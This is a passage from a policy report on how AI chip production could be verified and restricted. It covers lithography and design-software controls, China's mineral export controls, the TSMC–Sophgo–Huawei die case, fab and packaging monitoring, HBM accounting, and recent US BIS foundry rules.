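Restriction requires agreement from the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and their toolmakers, and Germany could interrupt ASML's supplies. The MATCH Act would let Washington pressure the other parties instead of winning their consent. ChinaTalk lists fines, asset seizures and loss of access to American technology as possible penalties for ASML or Tokyo Electron. That might work for restriction, but verification would suffer if the Dutch became less willing to share ASML's records. If Washington refused most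 service licences, toolmakers would also be able to observe much less of what happens in Chinese factories. Washington might make better use of the licensing rule by approving some servicing if the company reports each machine's location and condition.

### Design software, May to July 2025

Chip designers use electronic design automation software to lay out billions of transistors and check that the circuits will work. The dominant suppliers are Synopsys and Cadence, both American, and Siemens EDA, a US-based business owned by the German company Siemens. A supplier knows who holds its licences and which tools they use, and support requests may reveal that a customer is working on an advanced chip. That could give a year or more of warning before production starts. But the customer normally keeps the design itself, and the supplier can't tell from a licence how many chips a factory will later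 make.

In late May 2025 the US government sent the three suppliers letters requiring a licence for sales to China. It had not negotiated an agreement with allies first. Within days, Synopsys halted sales and services in China and withdrew its financial forecasts. The government lifted the requirement on 2 July, and the suppliers began restoring access.

Washington could act this quickly because it had authority over all three suppliers. The House text of the MATCH Act provides for the same kind of letter to the heads of foreign toolmakers.

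We can learn little from the episode about how much a long stop would hurt. Chinese designers could keep using software already on their computers, at least until their licences ran out, and foundries could keep printing finished designs. A stop of several years would be more serious, because new manufacturing processes need updated software, but it would also give Chinese software companies a captive market and time to improve.

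The reversal was part of a trade deal in which China agreed to allow more rare earth exports. A single government had been able to impose the measure, but China had enough leverage elsewhere in the supply chain to get it removed.

### Materials

China's leverage comes from refining and mining. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that in 2025 China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony. China was also the leading producer of germanium. It dominates the processing of rare earths, a group of metals that go into the strong magnets toolmakers use.

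China has imposed these controls in stages, and by late 2026 several were on hold:

| Control | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials for the US, from December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Stricter checks on graphite buyers in the US, from December 2024 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Ban on dual-use goods for US military users or purposes, from December 2024 | In force |
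| General licence requirements for the minerals | In force |
| Additional rare-earth controls, from October 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |

Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026) gives the official terms of the suspension, which covers only one clause of the 2024 order. The clause on military users still applies, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US research organisation, told VOA that the extension suspends restrictions aimed at the United States but leaves China's control system in place (*China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute* reports uncertainty over whether Beijing will ease its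 rare-earth restrictions on Japan, whose cooperation is necessary for lithography controls.

The October 2025 rules also covered products made abroad if they contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese processing technology. The United States regulates foreign machines in a similar way, and a toolmaker could be subject to both sets of rules. ASML began preparing for shortages, especially of magnets, in early 2024 and reported that the 2025 controls had no material effect on its customers.

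Materials are the least informative of these supplies for verification. Chinese officials learn something from licensing, since applicants may have to say who will use a material and for what. But a shipment of gallium reveals almost nothing about AI, because AI processors are silicon chips and gallium goes mainly into other components, such as radio chips, power electronics and the lasers in optical links. A gallium shortage could hold up AI servers, but it would affect many other industries too.

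### How long a denial takes to reduce AI chip output

A refusal starts to reduce output only when stocks run out or machines fail. Partly finished wafers can delay the effect further, since turning a wafer into finished chips takes up to six months, according to ASML. The estimates below are rough and are measured from the day the refusal begins.

| What a government denies | Likely delay before AI chip output suffers | Main reason |
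|---|---|---|
| New lithography machines | 1 to 2 years, and then mainly slower growth | Existing machines keep running |
| Servicing and spare parts | Months for the first losses, 12 to 18 months for most of the effect | Machines fail at different times |
| Design software | 1 to 3 years | Finished designs remain usable |
| Rare earths for toolmakers | 1 to 3 years | Toolmakers hold stocks, and existing machines keep running |
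| Gallium and germanium | Several months to 2 years | Users have stocks and some other sources |

Suppose a chipmaker has 100 lithography machines and plans to add 20 in a year. If the supplier refuses to sell the new ones, capacity ends the year 17% below the plan but no lower than at the start. To cut existing production, a government has to deny servicing and parts.

The servicing estimate is the most uncertain. ChinaTalk cites experts who think all the affected machines could be inoperable within a year, but it also gives reasons to doubt this. Most of the toolmakers' engineers in China are local hires, who could stay and work for the factories. Chinese companies could supply some parts, including light sources for lithography machines, and unauthorised copies of other parts are common. If these substitutes work, output might fall only modestly.

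Chips already in data centres keep working whatever happens to the factories, and better algorithms make them more useful for training while the denial takes effect.

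## Assessing chip fabrication

Fabrication is the first stage at which a recognisable part of an AI chip exists. A foundry makes the processor dies, so unlike a toolmaker it can count them. But it works from other companies' designs and often hands the dies over before they become finished products, so it knows much less about what the dies are for than about what it made.

### What a foundry knows about an order

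Customers design a chip for one particular manufacturing process, so the foundry always knows the process generation. (Names such as "7-nanometre" are labels for successive generations and no longer measure any part of the circuit.) The foundry also knows the size of the die, because it has to fit copies onto the wafer, and the number of wafers, because it charges for them. These facts set an upper limit on the number of dies. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a common approximation is:

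dies per wafer ≈ π(d/2)² ÷ A − πd ÷ √(2A)

The subtracted term accounts for incomplete dies at the wafer's edge. A standard 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 64 dies of 800 square millimetres, which is close to the size of the largest AI processors. An order of 10,000 wafers can therefore produce at most 640,000 such dies, and defects ruin some of them.

The number of transistors on a die gives a rough idea of its computing power, and a foundry can estimate it without opening the design. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, a January 2025 rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security, defines the estimate as follows:

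approximated transistor count = transistors the process can fit per square millimetre × die area

The estimate tends to be too high because few designs fill the whole die at maximum density. Nvidia's A100, for example, has about 54 billion transistors on an 826-square-millimetre die. The formula gives 74 billion, assuming 90 million per square millimetre, a typical figure for a 7-nanometre process.

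| Fact | What the foundry has to go on |
|---|---|
| Process generation, die size, wafers made | Its own work |
| Transistors per die | An estimate from process and die size |
| Number of working dies | Its own test results, if it does the testing |
| Customer of record | The order and company documents, which it can check |
| Final package | Its own work if it packages the chip, otherwise the word of the customer or packager |
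| Final performance | Mainly the customer's statement |
| Real end user | The customer's statement |

### What it may not know

In the preamble to the January 2025 rule, BIS acknowledges a gap in its earlier guidance that bears on the last three rows. It had told foundries to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors. It then found that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the export limits, and the guidance did not help foundries assess those chips.

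A customer can also avoid detection by ordering dies just under the suspicious transistor count and hiring a different company to package them into a more powerful product. For example, two dies with 45 billion transistors each would make a product with 90 billion, though neither die would look suspicious at the foundry. BIS therefore says that a foundry can verify the process generation immediately, but that verifying the transistor count takes communication between the foundry and the packager.

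Even foundries that do their own packaging can misjudge a chip's performance. They receive the design file, but BIS notes that their contracts may forbid them from analysing it and that performance is hard to judge from a design file. Performance also depends on choices the designer can make after fabrication, such as the clock rate and which parts of the chip to switch off.

The end user's identity is the easiest fact to falsify. BIS describes persistent attempts by Chinese companies to evade the controls through intermediaries and shell companies. A foundry can check whether its customer exists and who owns it, but it can't see a private arrangement to pass the dies on to someone else.

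### How TSMC made dies for Huawei

One such arrangement supplied Huawei with AI processor dies from TSMC for many months. TSMC told Taiwan News that it had stopped all shipments to Huawei in mid-September 2020, after the United States tightened its restrictions on the company. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reports that Huawei then gave chip designs to Sophgo, a Chinese design company, which submitted them to TSMC as its own order.

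In a letter to BIS, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) calls Sophgo a front company for Huawei and says that TSMC made roughly $500 million worth of wafers for it. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei* puts the reported quantity at nearly 3 million chips. Neither figure comes from TSMC's accounts, but they are consistent with each other. At 60 working dies per wafer, 3 million dies would take 50,000 wafers. A $500 million total would then mean $10,000 per wafer, a plausible price at 7 nanometres. Even if each die were only a third as fast as an H100, together they would equal about a million H100s.

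TSMC's production records could have been accurate even though the chip was really Huawei's. TSMC knew the process, the wafer count and the die size from its own work, and the customer of record was Sophgo. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* argues that the order should still have raised an alarm, because a die with tens of billions of transistors is expensive to develop and Sophgo was little known. Sophgo's ties to Bitmain, a large maker of bitcoin-mining machines, may have made a big order for advanced chips seem less odd.

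In October 2024, TechInsights, a Canadian research firm outside the supply chain, took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B processor and found a die that TSMC had made. *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) cites people familiar with the investigation who said the die matched an order from Sophgo. The foundry's records therefore gave no warning, but they were good enough to trace the die once it was found.

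Evertiq reports that TSMC informed the US and Taiwanese governments and stopped supplying Sophgo. Sophgo said it had no direct business links with Huawei and sent TSMC a report to support this (*TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments*, by Tom's Hardware). In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips of 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). The January 2025 rule then required foundries to presume that advanced chips are controlled unless a trusted party vouches for them.

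TSMC could also face a fine under US law of up to twice the value of the transactions, or $1 billion on a $500 million order, but the House committee still called the penalty "potential" in August 2026. For comparison, the hard-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 for shipping Huawei more than $1.1 billion of drives. TSMC has since become more cautious and dropped another customer, the Singapore company PowerAIR, after an internal investigation. None of this recovered the dies, and Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights found TSMC dies in several samples of a later Huawei processor, the Ascend 910C, a year after the first discovery.

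The legal remedy then came into doubt. In a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that the foundry rule relied on a worldwide licence requirement in another regulation, which BIS had stopped enforcing in May 2025. The House committee's chairman agreed that the legal position was ambiguous but said that, to his knowledge, TSMC and other foundries had kept following the rule.

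A new BIS rule, in force since 19 November 2026, relies less on foundries' own judgement. Until then, TSMC could examine certain Chinese designs itself and clear those that fell below the limits. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) reports that TSMC can no longer do so and has halted affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer gets a US licence. TSMC also now looks more closely at customers' parent companies, major shareholders, packagers and shipping routes. According to one source, some Chinese AI chip designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rule took effect.

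The process generation is easy to verify, but many harmless products use the same one, including phones, televisions and cars that contain 16-nanometre chips. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* describes TSMC holding back shipments to both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it checks them. A regulator that can't observe a chip's performance has to choose between trusting customers' statements and delaying a lot of ordinary trade.

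### How fab monitoring would work

Export rules ask the foundry to judge its customers. Under a monitoring agreement, inspectors would follow the dies instead, whoever the customer claimed to be. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, outlines such a system, run by an international consortium of governments on behalf of all the states involved. Combined with later proposals and with the accounting that a chip balance needs, it would work roughly like this:

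1. States declare their fabs. Shavit counted fewer than two dozen worldwide in 2023 that could produce chips at 14 nanometres or below. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover every plant that makes AI chips or potentially could.
2. Inspectors count wafers. Shavit suggests continuous video of key machines, as in nuclear fuel plants. Inspectors could compare the footage with the fab's production log and its deliveries of blank wafers, so that a false log alone would not hide an extra batch.
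3. Inspectors check the yield, the share of dies that work, by counting the rejects as well as the good dies.
4. Every wafer, and later every die, carries an identity. A finished chip needs a unique number that nobody can alter.
5. Each handover has a sender and a recipient on record. Shavit stresses secure transport at this stage because the plants that cut and package wafers are less concentrated than the fabs. If dies go missing, the last recorded holder is responsible.
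6. The chip's number goes into a directory of owners, which they must update when they resell a chip or one breaks.
7. Inspectors test the system with random checks. Scher and Thiergart also recommend interviews and whistleblower programmes, which can expose false claims about chip production that the paperwork would not.

A fab could pass off working dies as scrap, just as a packaging plant could with chips, and slightly understating its yield could hide many of them. Suppose a fab makes 10,000 wafers with 64 large dies each. It reports a 60% yield, or 384,000 working dies, but the true yield is 65%, or 416,000, so it could divert 32,000. If these all became chips as fast as an H100, they could perform about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at 50% utilisation in FP16, twelve times the EU's higher threshold. However, the reported yield implies 256,000 rejects, and inspectors who counted them would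 find only 224,000. To make up the difference, the fab would need defective dies from elsewhere, which identity marks are meant to prevent.

This system would have made Huawei's scheme harder, though not impossible. The records would have listed Sophgo as the holder of some 3 million dies, and inspectors could have asked to see the products it had made from them. Sophgo might have shown them fake invoices, so the verifier would also need to find the buyers' chips and occasionally take one apart, as TechInsights did.

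Deciding which wafers to follow is harder than counting them. AI processors make up only about an eighth of advanced logic production, so counting every wafer as AI hardware would give an estimate about eight times too high. Because it is hard to tell what a chip does from its exterior, Scher and colleagues leave the definition of an AI chip to a technical annex. One workable compromise might be to count all wafers at the relevant processes but track only large dies to their owners. That would cover most of today's leading AI processors, but designers could respond by splitting a processor into several smaller dies and joining them in the package.

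Scher and colleagues propose halting AI chip production at any plant where tracking is infeasible or not yet in place. They would also let the treaty's executive council cap the world's annual output, so that no state could build up enough spare capacity for a sudden breakout. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists another option, letting fabs make only authorised designs. Inspectors can check a cap by counting wafers and dies, but to check authorisation they have to compare what the fab prints with an approved design, which exposes customers' secrets.

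### Confidentiality

Chip designers trust foundries with their designs, which are their most valuable property, often a year or more before a product goes on sale. A foundry that admitted inspectors could lose customers, and an inspector might pass designs or manufacturing methods to a rival state. If contracts can stop even the foundry from analysing a design file, an outsider would presumably have less right to see it.

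Most of the procedure, however, doesn't require access to the design. Inspectors can count wafers, measure dies and follow serial numbers without seeing a circuit, and they can estimate the transistor count from the die area and the process. Much of the design also stops being secret once the chip goes on sale, since any buyer can take it apart. Comparing a finished die with the one the foundry made would therefore tell a competitor little it couldn't already learn, although this doesn't help a designer whose chip is still unreleased.

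Foundries could also demand contracts that let them share data with inspectors. If only one did, some customers might move to a competitor, but if TSMC, Samsung and Intel all did, customers would have almost nowhere else to go. TSMC's new questions about shareholders and shipping routes suggest that customers will accept a good deal of scrutiny if they can't get chips without it.

Yields are the hardest secret to protect because a chip balance requires them, and they reveal how well a foundry's process works and what its chips cost to make. Inspectors could keep the figures on site and report only whether the balance adds up. The IAEA, whose model agreement requires it to protect commercial secrets, works under similar constraints. But a state that distrusts the inspectors would then have to accept their conclusion without seeing the figures. The confidentiality objection is therefore fairly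 weak against counting chips and stronger against checking designs. It is strongest in fabs that also make military chips, where the host government would probably want some production lines closed to foreigners.

### Could an undeclared fab make leading AI chips?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today, because such a plant would be too large and complex to hide. Making 2,600 H100-class chips, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, would take only 87 wafers at 60 dies per wafer and a 50% yield, or about 430 wafers at a 10% yield. But making even one good wafer takes hundreds of processing steps and nearly all the machines of a full-sized fab, along with clean rooms, ultrapure water, special gases and experienced engineers, so a secret fab can't shrink in proportion to its output.

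Several kinds of evidence could reveal one:

- Lithography machines are the best lead. Shavit would detect new fabs by monitoring the supply of these machines. A secret fab would more likely use second-hand immersion machines, which are harder to trace than EUV ones, and accept lower yields.
- Construction and power use would be visible from outside. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* includes surveillance for new fabs, and satellites and electricity records could also show whether a fab that a state claims to have shut is still running.
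- The chips themselves carry traces of the process that made them. TechInsights could tell that TSMC had made the Huawei die, and not the Chinese foundry SMIC as earlier reports had said. A die that matched no declared process would point to an unknown fab, if investigators could get hold of one.

This could change if an agreement set a lower limit on training. Developers could then break the limit with fewer or less advanced chips, which a smaller and simpler fab could make. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden data centres would become a problem sooner, because even a small fab is easier to find than the data centres that would matter at that limit. They suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips to keep fab controls effective for longer.

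For now, an extra batch of wafers in a declared fab or a well-known fab that refuses inspectors seems a more realistic danger than a secret plant. Satellites can confirm that a fab closed to inspectors exists and is operating, but they can't count the dies it makes. If its government has not accepted the agreement, the treaty's members can only demand the halt in production that the treaty prescribes.

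### Whose cooperation it takes

TSMC and Taiwan come first because TSMC makes nearly all AI processors outside China, so its records alone would cover most of the flow of these chips. Inspectors could work in TSMC's main fabs only if Taiwan's government admitted them, and because Taiwan is excluded from most treaties, this would require a separate arrangement. Inspections at TSMC's fabs abroad, including those in the United States and Japan, would need the host governments' permission.

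The US government can obtain some of this information without a treaty. TSMC's machines contain American technology, which makes its Taiwanese operations subject to US export rules. The order of November 2024 shows how quickly the US government can stop a shipment. The government already requires foundries to report the quantities they make for some designers. But China would have little reason to trust a count that only the United States could see, so a treaty would need inspectors both sides accept.

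Samsung and South Korea come next, followed by Intel and the United States. Including them would add little coverage today, but if they were left out, a customer could avoid monitoring by moving its orders to them. The move would be slow, since a designer has to rework a chip for another foundry's process, but a determined government could wait. Samsung is already subject to the same US pressure as TSMC and also suspended some shipments to Chinese customers in November 2026. Intel is under direct US jurisdiction but also has fabs in Ireland and Israel. The output of SMIC and other Chinese foundries would remain uncounted unless Beijing admitted inspectors.

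## Assessing high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging

A processor die can't be used for training when it leaves the foundry, because it holds little memory and its connections are too fine for a circuit board. Packaging solves both problems by joining the die to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and mounting them on a base that fits the board. The packager is therefore the first firm to see the whole chip, and inspectors can compare its output with what the foundry and the memory makers sent it.

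### What HBM and CoWoS do

HBM is ordinary computer memory built as a stack of eight or more thin dies, connected by thousands of vertical wires called through-silicon vias. This design leaves room for far more connections to the processor. Each stack in an H100 has 1,024 data lines, compared with 64 on a standard PC memory module.

The H100's five stacks supply about 3.35 terabytes of data a second. At its FP16 peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the chip can perform about 295 operations in the time one byte takes to arrive. The processor therefore stays busy only if it reuses each number many times. With memory ten times slower, it would need ten times as much reuse to stay busy and would spend far more of a training run waiting for data.

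CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate", is named for the order of assembly. TSMC places processor dies and HBM stacks side by side on a silicon wafer printed with very fine wiring. It then cuts the wafer into pieces, each carrying one set of dies and stacks (two dies and eight stacks for Nvidia's B200), and attaches each piece to a substrate, a small board with coarser connections. Nearly all high-end AI chips use CoWoS, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that packaging, final assembly and testing take about eight weeks.

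Before packaging, inspectors can examine only separate parts. A large die could end up in a graphics card or a network switch, and a stack of HBM looks the same whichever processor it will serve. Once a plant has put several stacks beside a large processor, the product is probably an AI chip, because few other chips need so much memory bandwidth, though some network chips and processors for scientific computing do. An inspector can count the dies and stacks before the lid goes on, or x-ray the package afterwards. Final tests also measure how fast the chip runs and which parts of it work, so whoever runs them doesn't have to rely on the designer's claims about its speed.

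HBM is an imperfect marker, though. Cerebras, an American company, makes AI processors that keep their working memory on the processor, so an inspector who looked only for HBM would miss them. An inspector also can't tell from a packaged chip where it will go or who will use it.

### How much of each component goes into AI chips

Packaging lines handle much less work unrelated to AI than fabs do. Epoch AI calculated that chips designed by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 and over 90% of its HBM by value, but about 12% of its advanced logic. It divided the chips' consumption by world supply to get each share.

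For consumption, it estimated how many chips each designer sold and added unsold stock at Nvidia and AMD. It then multiplied by what each type of chip contains, allowing for defects. The supply side needed a different method for each component:

- For logic wafers, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from its 3- and 5-nanometre processes by estimated wafer prices, then scaled the result up because TSMC has only about 90% of the market.
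- For CoWoS, it took analysts' estimates of TSMC's monthly capacity at the end of each year and drew a straight line between them.
- For HBM, it used the size of the market in dollars, which Micron put at $35 billion for 2025.

A factory uses logic, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging weeks before the finished chip goes on sale, so Epoch AI counted logic supply from 16 weeks earlier and memory and packaging supply from eight weeks earlier. It ran the calculation many times with different plausible inputs and reported the median.

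The supply figures show how much work a monitor would have at each node. The last two rows below use the midpoint of each range.

| | Fab monitor | Packaging monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers to examine | 3.2–3.5 million | 580,000–625,000 |
| Share for the four designers' AI chips | about 12% | over 90% |
| Wafers for those chips | about 400,000 | over 540,000 |
| Other wafers to sift through | about 2.9 million | under 60,000 |

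The fab monitor examines about eight wafers for each one that holds AI processors, while the packaging monitor examines about 1.1. The two kinds of wafer hold different numbers of chips, so the third row compares only the monitors' workloads. The real gap is probably wider, because Epoch AI counted only wafers at 3 to 5 nanometres. TSMC unknowingly made dies for Huawei on a 7-nanometre process, and a monitor trying to catch a similar order would have to watch those lines too.

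Almost all the inputs are estimates, because companies don't publish sales by chip model and TSMC doesn't disclose its packaging capacity. Capacity can exceed output, in which case AI's share of CoWoS work would be even higher. HBM shares by value may differ from shares by number of stacks, since newer memory costs more. Epoch AI left out stocks of Google's and Amazon's chips, so it probably understates how much those two consumed. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that TSMC shipped about 1.19 million 3-nanometre wafers in 2025, fairly close to Epoch AI's 1.28 million, which gives some support to the logic figures.

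None of these errors seems large enough to reverse the contrast. If the true shares were 20% for logic and 80% for CoWoS, a fab monitor would still examine five wafers for each relevant one, while a packaging monitor would examine 1.25. More importantly, Epoch AI measured the share of CoWoS that goes to AI, not the share of the world's AI hardware that passes through CoWoS. Chips that Chinese companies package in China are missing from the CoWoS supply figure, and a monitor at TSMC would miss them too.

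Epoch AI also publishes quarterly estimates up to the end of 2025, though it has more confidence in the annual totals than in any single quarter. These estimates assume that logic wafers are ready about 10 weeks before a chip ships instead of 16. Because production was growing, the shorter lead time raises the relevant supply to about 3.6 million wafers and would lower the logic share from 12% to about 11%. The packaging workload is growing faster. Analysts expected CoWoS capacity to rise from about 70,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to between 90,000 and 110,000 a month at the end of 2026. If capacity grew steadily, a packaging monitor would have had to cover about a million wafers in 2026.

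### The January 2025 rule

US export rules already use what packagers know. The due-diligence rule that BIS issued in January 2025 covers logic chips made at 16/14 nanometres or below, or with the three-dimensional transistors typical of those processes. When a foundry or an outsourced assembly and test company (OSAT) wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that it is a controlled data-centre chip. The exporter has to treat it as one unless it can overcome the presumption in one of three ways:

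1. BIS trusts the designer. It listed 33 "approved" designers, including Nvidia, AMD and Apple. Others could count as "authorised" if they had their headquarters in Taiwan or certain other countries, mostly US allies, and no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. They also had to give the foundry information about themselves, which it reports to BIS every quarter along with the quantities it sold.
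2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and the other embargoed countries, and attests that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved OSAT packages the chip and makes the same attestation. BIS approved 24 companies, including ASE, Amkor, Intel, Samsung and TSMC.

The first route has been narrower since 13 April 2026, because a designer must now also apply for approval to count as authorised. That status expires 180 days after the application. For chips without HBM, the transistor limit in the other two routes rises to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

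The limit applies to the total number of transistors across all the dies in a package. Suppose a customer orders dies with 20 billion transistors each. On a 7-nanometre process that fits 90 million transistors per square millimetre, each die would cover about 222 square millimetres, roughly a quarter the size of the largest AI processors. A foundry that saw only the individual dies would find each one well below the limit. If a packager then joins two of them, the total is 40 billion and the packager can't make the attestation. Leaving out the HBM wouldn't help even in 2029, because the count has to be below 40 billion.

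Most consumer products fall below the threshold. For example, a phone processor of 100 square millimetres, made on a process that fits up to 200 million transistors per square millimetre, would have at most 20 billion. However, the rule applies to each package separately, so a customer could order large numbers of packages with 29 billion transistors each and connect them on a circuit board. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so three such packages would match it by that crude measure, although the slower links between them would reduce performance somewhat. Inspectors who count packages and convert them to H100-equivalents would still notice such an order.

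An attestation combines two companies' knowledge. The packager knows the number and size of the dies it mounts and whether the package includes HBM. It may need the foundry to tell it which process made the dies, because a newer process fits many more transistors into the same area. A foundry that does its own packaging has all these facts, which is why BIS says it will know "definitively" whether the package exceeds the limit. The second route is therefore the best informed but the least independent, since one company supplies all the evidence.

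BIS relies on its own vetting to make the OSATs' statements credible. It reviews a company's ownership and export record, can visit before approving it, and can withdraw approval later. It won't consider companies with headquarters or parents in embargoed countries, because those governments might press them to give foundries false information. China could raise the same objection to a list that only Washington controls, so a treaty would need its own method of approving packagers.

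### What changed for foundries and packagers in November 2026

BIS released a new rule in mid-November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work, according to its press release (BIS, 2026). The rule mostly concerns access to chips in foreign data centres, but it also makes two changes for foundries and packagers, which National Law Review (2026) describes in detail.

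The first change removes both attestation routes for some designers. It applies if the designer or its ultimate parent is in any of three US groups of countries of concern, which include China and Russia. It also applies to five newly controlled countries: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Foundries and packagers have to check both the designer's location and its parent's headquarters, since either can rule out the attestation routes.

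The second is a new licence requirement for shipping controlled data-centre chips to any destination if their designer is neither approved nor authorised. The foundry controls had relied on the AI Diffusion Rule, an unenforced regulation that BIS has now formally withdrawn. The new requirement gives them their own legal basis.

| Designer | Before 19 November 2026 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, such as Nvidia | No attestation needed | No change |
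| Authorised | No attestation needed, but the foundry reports to BIS | No change |
| Neither, and outside the affected countries | Attestation can clear a chip below the limit | No change |
| Neither, and in an affected country or with a parent there | Attestation can clear a chip below the limit | Attestation no longer counts |

If a small company in Singapore designed a 20-billion-transistor chip for security cameras, TSMC or ASE could previously have attested to the transistor count and shipped the chip without a licence. Now the company has to become an approved designer, or its supplier has to treat the camera chip as a data-centre chip. A designer with a Chinese parent can't become approved, so its only option is a licence.

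*BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) presents these provisions as closing one of three routes by which Chinese companies could obtain advanced computing power, that of designing a chip and having a foreign foundry make it. Sophgo's order for Huawei took this route. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), an article in a South Korean technology newspaper, describes the method the rule is meant to stop, in which a Chinese company sets up a front in Southeast Asia and splits its design into chips that each stay below the transistor limit.

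The same article warns of harm to South Korean industry. Six of the 24 approved packagers are South Korean, and the customers who used the attestation routes were mainly small and medium-sized designers without approved status. The worry is reasonable, but the article doesn't estimate how much business is at risk. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) points out that Israel is outside the group of countries whose designers can be authorised, so Israeli designers without approval face immediate disruption.

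Other companies seem less affected. SkyeChip, a Malaysian chip designer, expects little effect, according to Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip sees no material impact from new US chip export restrictions*, but one company's expectations are weak evidence about the rest. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that parts of the rule were unexpected and advises companies to consider raising concerns with BIS. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, so most formal objections may be still to come.

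The change has a drawback for verification. In the affected countries, a packager's count of dies and transistors no longer settles whether a chip can ship. The decision depends on who the designer is, and ownership is easier to fake than the contents of a package. The rule may still work well as a restriction, since it makes small split-up orders harder to place, but a verifier would want packagers to keep recording the technical facts for every customer.

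### The HBM makers and the 2024 controls

SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron each know how many HBM stacks they sell, which generation they are, who pays for them and which plant receives them. Since over 90% of HBM by value goes into the four designers' AI chips, these records track AI chip production much more closely than a foundry's wafer count does. A memory maker doesn't necessarily know how fast the finished chip will be or who will buy it.

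BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) brought HBM under US export controls in December 2024. It covers stacks above a certain memory bandwidth density:

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth (gigabytes per second) ÷ area of the stack (square millimetres)

The export controls set a bandwidth density limit of 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. An HBM3 stack that moves 819 gigabytes a second and covers about 110 square millimetres has a bandwidth density of 7.4, so current AI memory is far above the limit. The controls also apply to HBM made in South Korea, because the factories there rely on American technology.

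A month later BIS corrected a related definition that determines which memory factories fall under its equipment controls. It had taken the dimensions of advanced memory from an industry roadmap, then found that real products were less dense than the roadmap predicted and fell outside the definition. The corrected version covers memory with more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre, down from 0.288, and adds any die with more than 3,000 through-silicon vias. The via threshold helps identify dies intended for stacking, because ordinary memory has little need for so many vertical connections.

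Buyers had time to prepare for the controls. In the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI could not attribute about 38% of the world's HBM supply to the four designers, and it notes that this fits reports of Chinese companies stockpiling memory. It estimates the whole market that quarter at $7.5 billion, so the unattributed part was worth about $2.9 billion. Some of it must have gone to other legitimate users, and some may be estimation error. If 10% of supply normally goes unattributed, the excess was about $2.1 billion. At an assumed price of $12 per gigabyte, that would buy enough memory for about 2.2 million chips with 80 gigabytes each, the same as an H100.

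That calculation gives only a rough idea of how large a stockpile could be. But the memory did reach Chinese AI chips, since the samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C in which TechInsights found TSMC dies also contained HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. A teardown can identify who made a stack, and sales records with serial numbers could establish what a teardown can't, which is whether the buyer acquired it legally before the controls or illegally afterwards.

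The controls also have a gap that packagers are well placed to notice. They cover HBM as a separate product, but not in the same way once it is in a package whose main function is processing. A buyer could have HBM mounted beside a cheap processor, import the package and remove the memory. Customs officers would see an ordinary chip, but the plant that assembled the package would know that its memory had far more bandwidth than the processor could use.

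### Checking chips against memory

Inspectors can use HBM to get a second count of AI chips, based on different companies' records. If they know how many stacks each chip model contains, they can compare the number of stacks that memory makers delivered with the number of chips produced.

Suppose a packager receives 5.1 million stacks in a quarter and ships 600,000 chips with eight stacks each, which accounts for 4.8 million. Another 18,750 chips, containing 150,000 stacks, fail, and the packager's stock of memory grows by 100,000 stacks. That leaves 50,000 stacks unaccounted for, enough for 10,000 chips like the H100. In 90 days, those chips could perform about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in FP16 at 50% utilisation, nearly four times the EU's higher threshold.

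This check matters most at TSMC, which fabricates most AI dies and also packages them. TSMC could alter both its fab records and its packaging records to make them balance. It would be harder for TSMC to explain having less memory than SK Hynix's records show. The memory makers' figures therefore provide much of the independence sought in nuclear accounting under INFCIRC/153.

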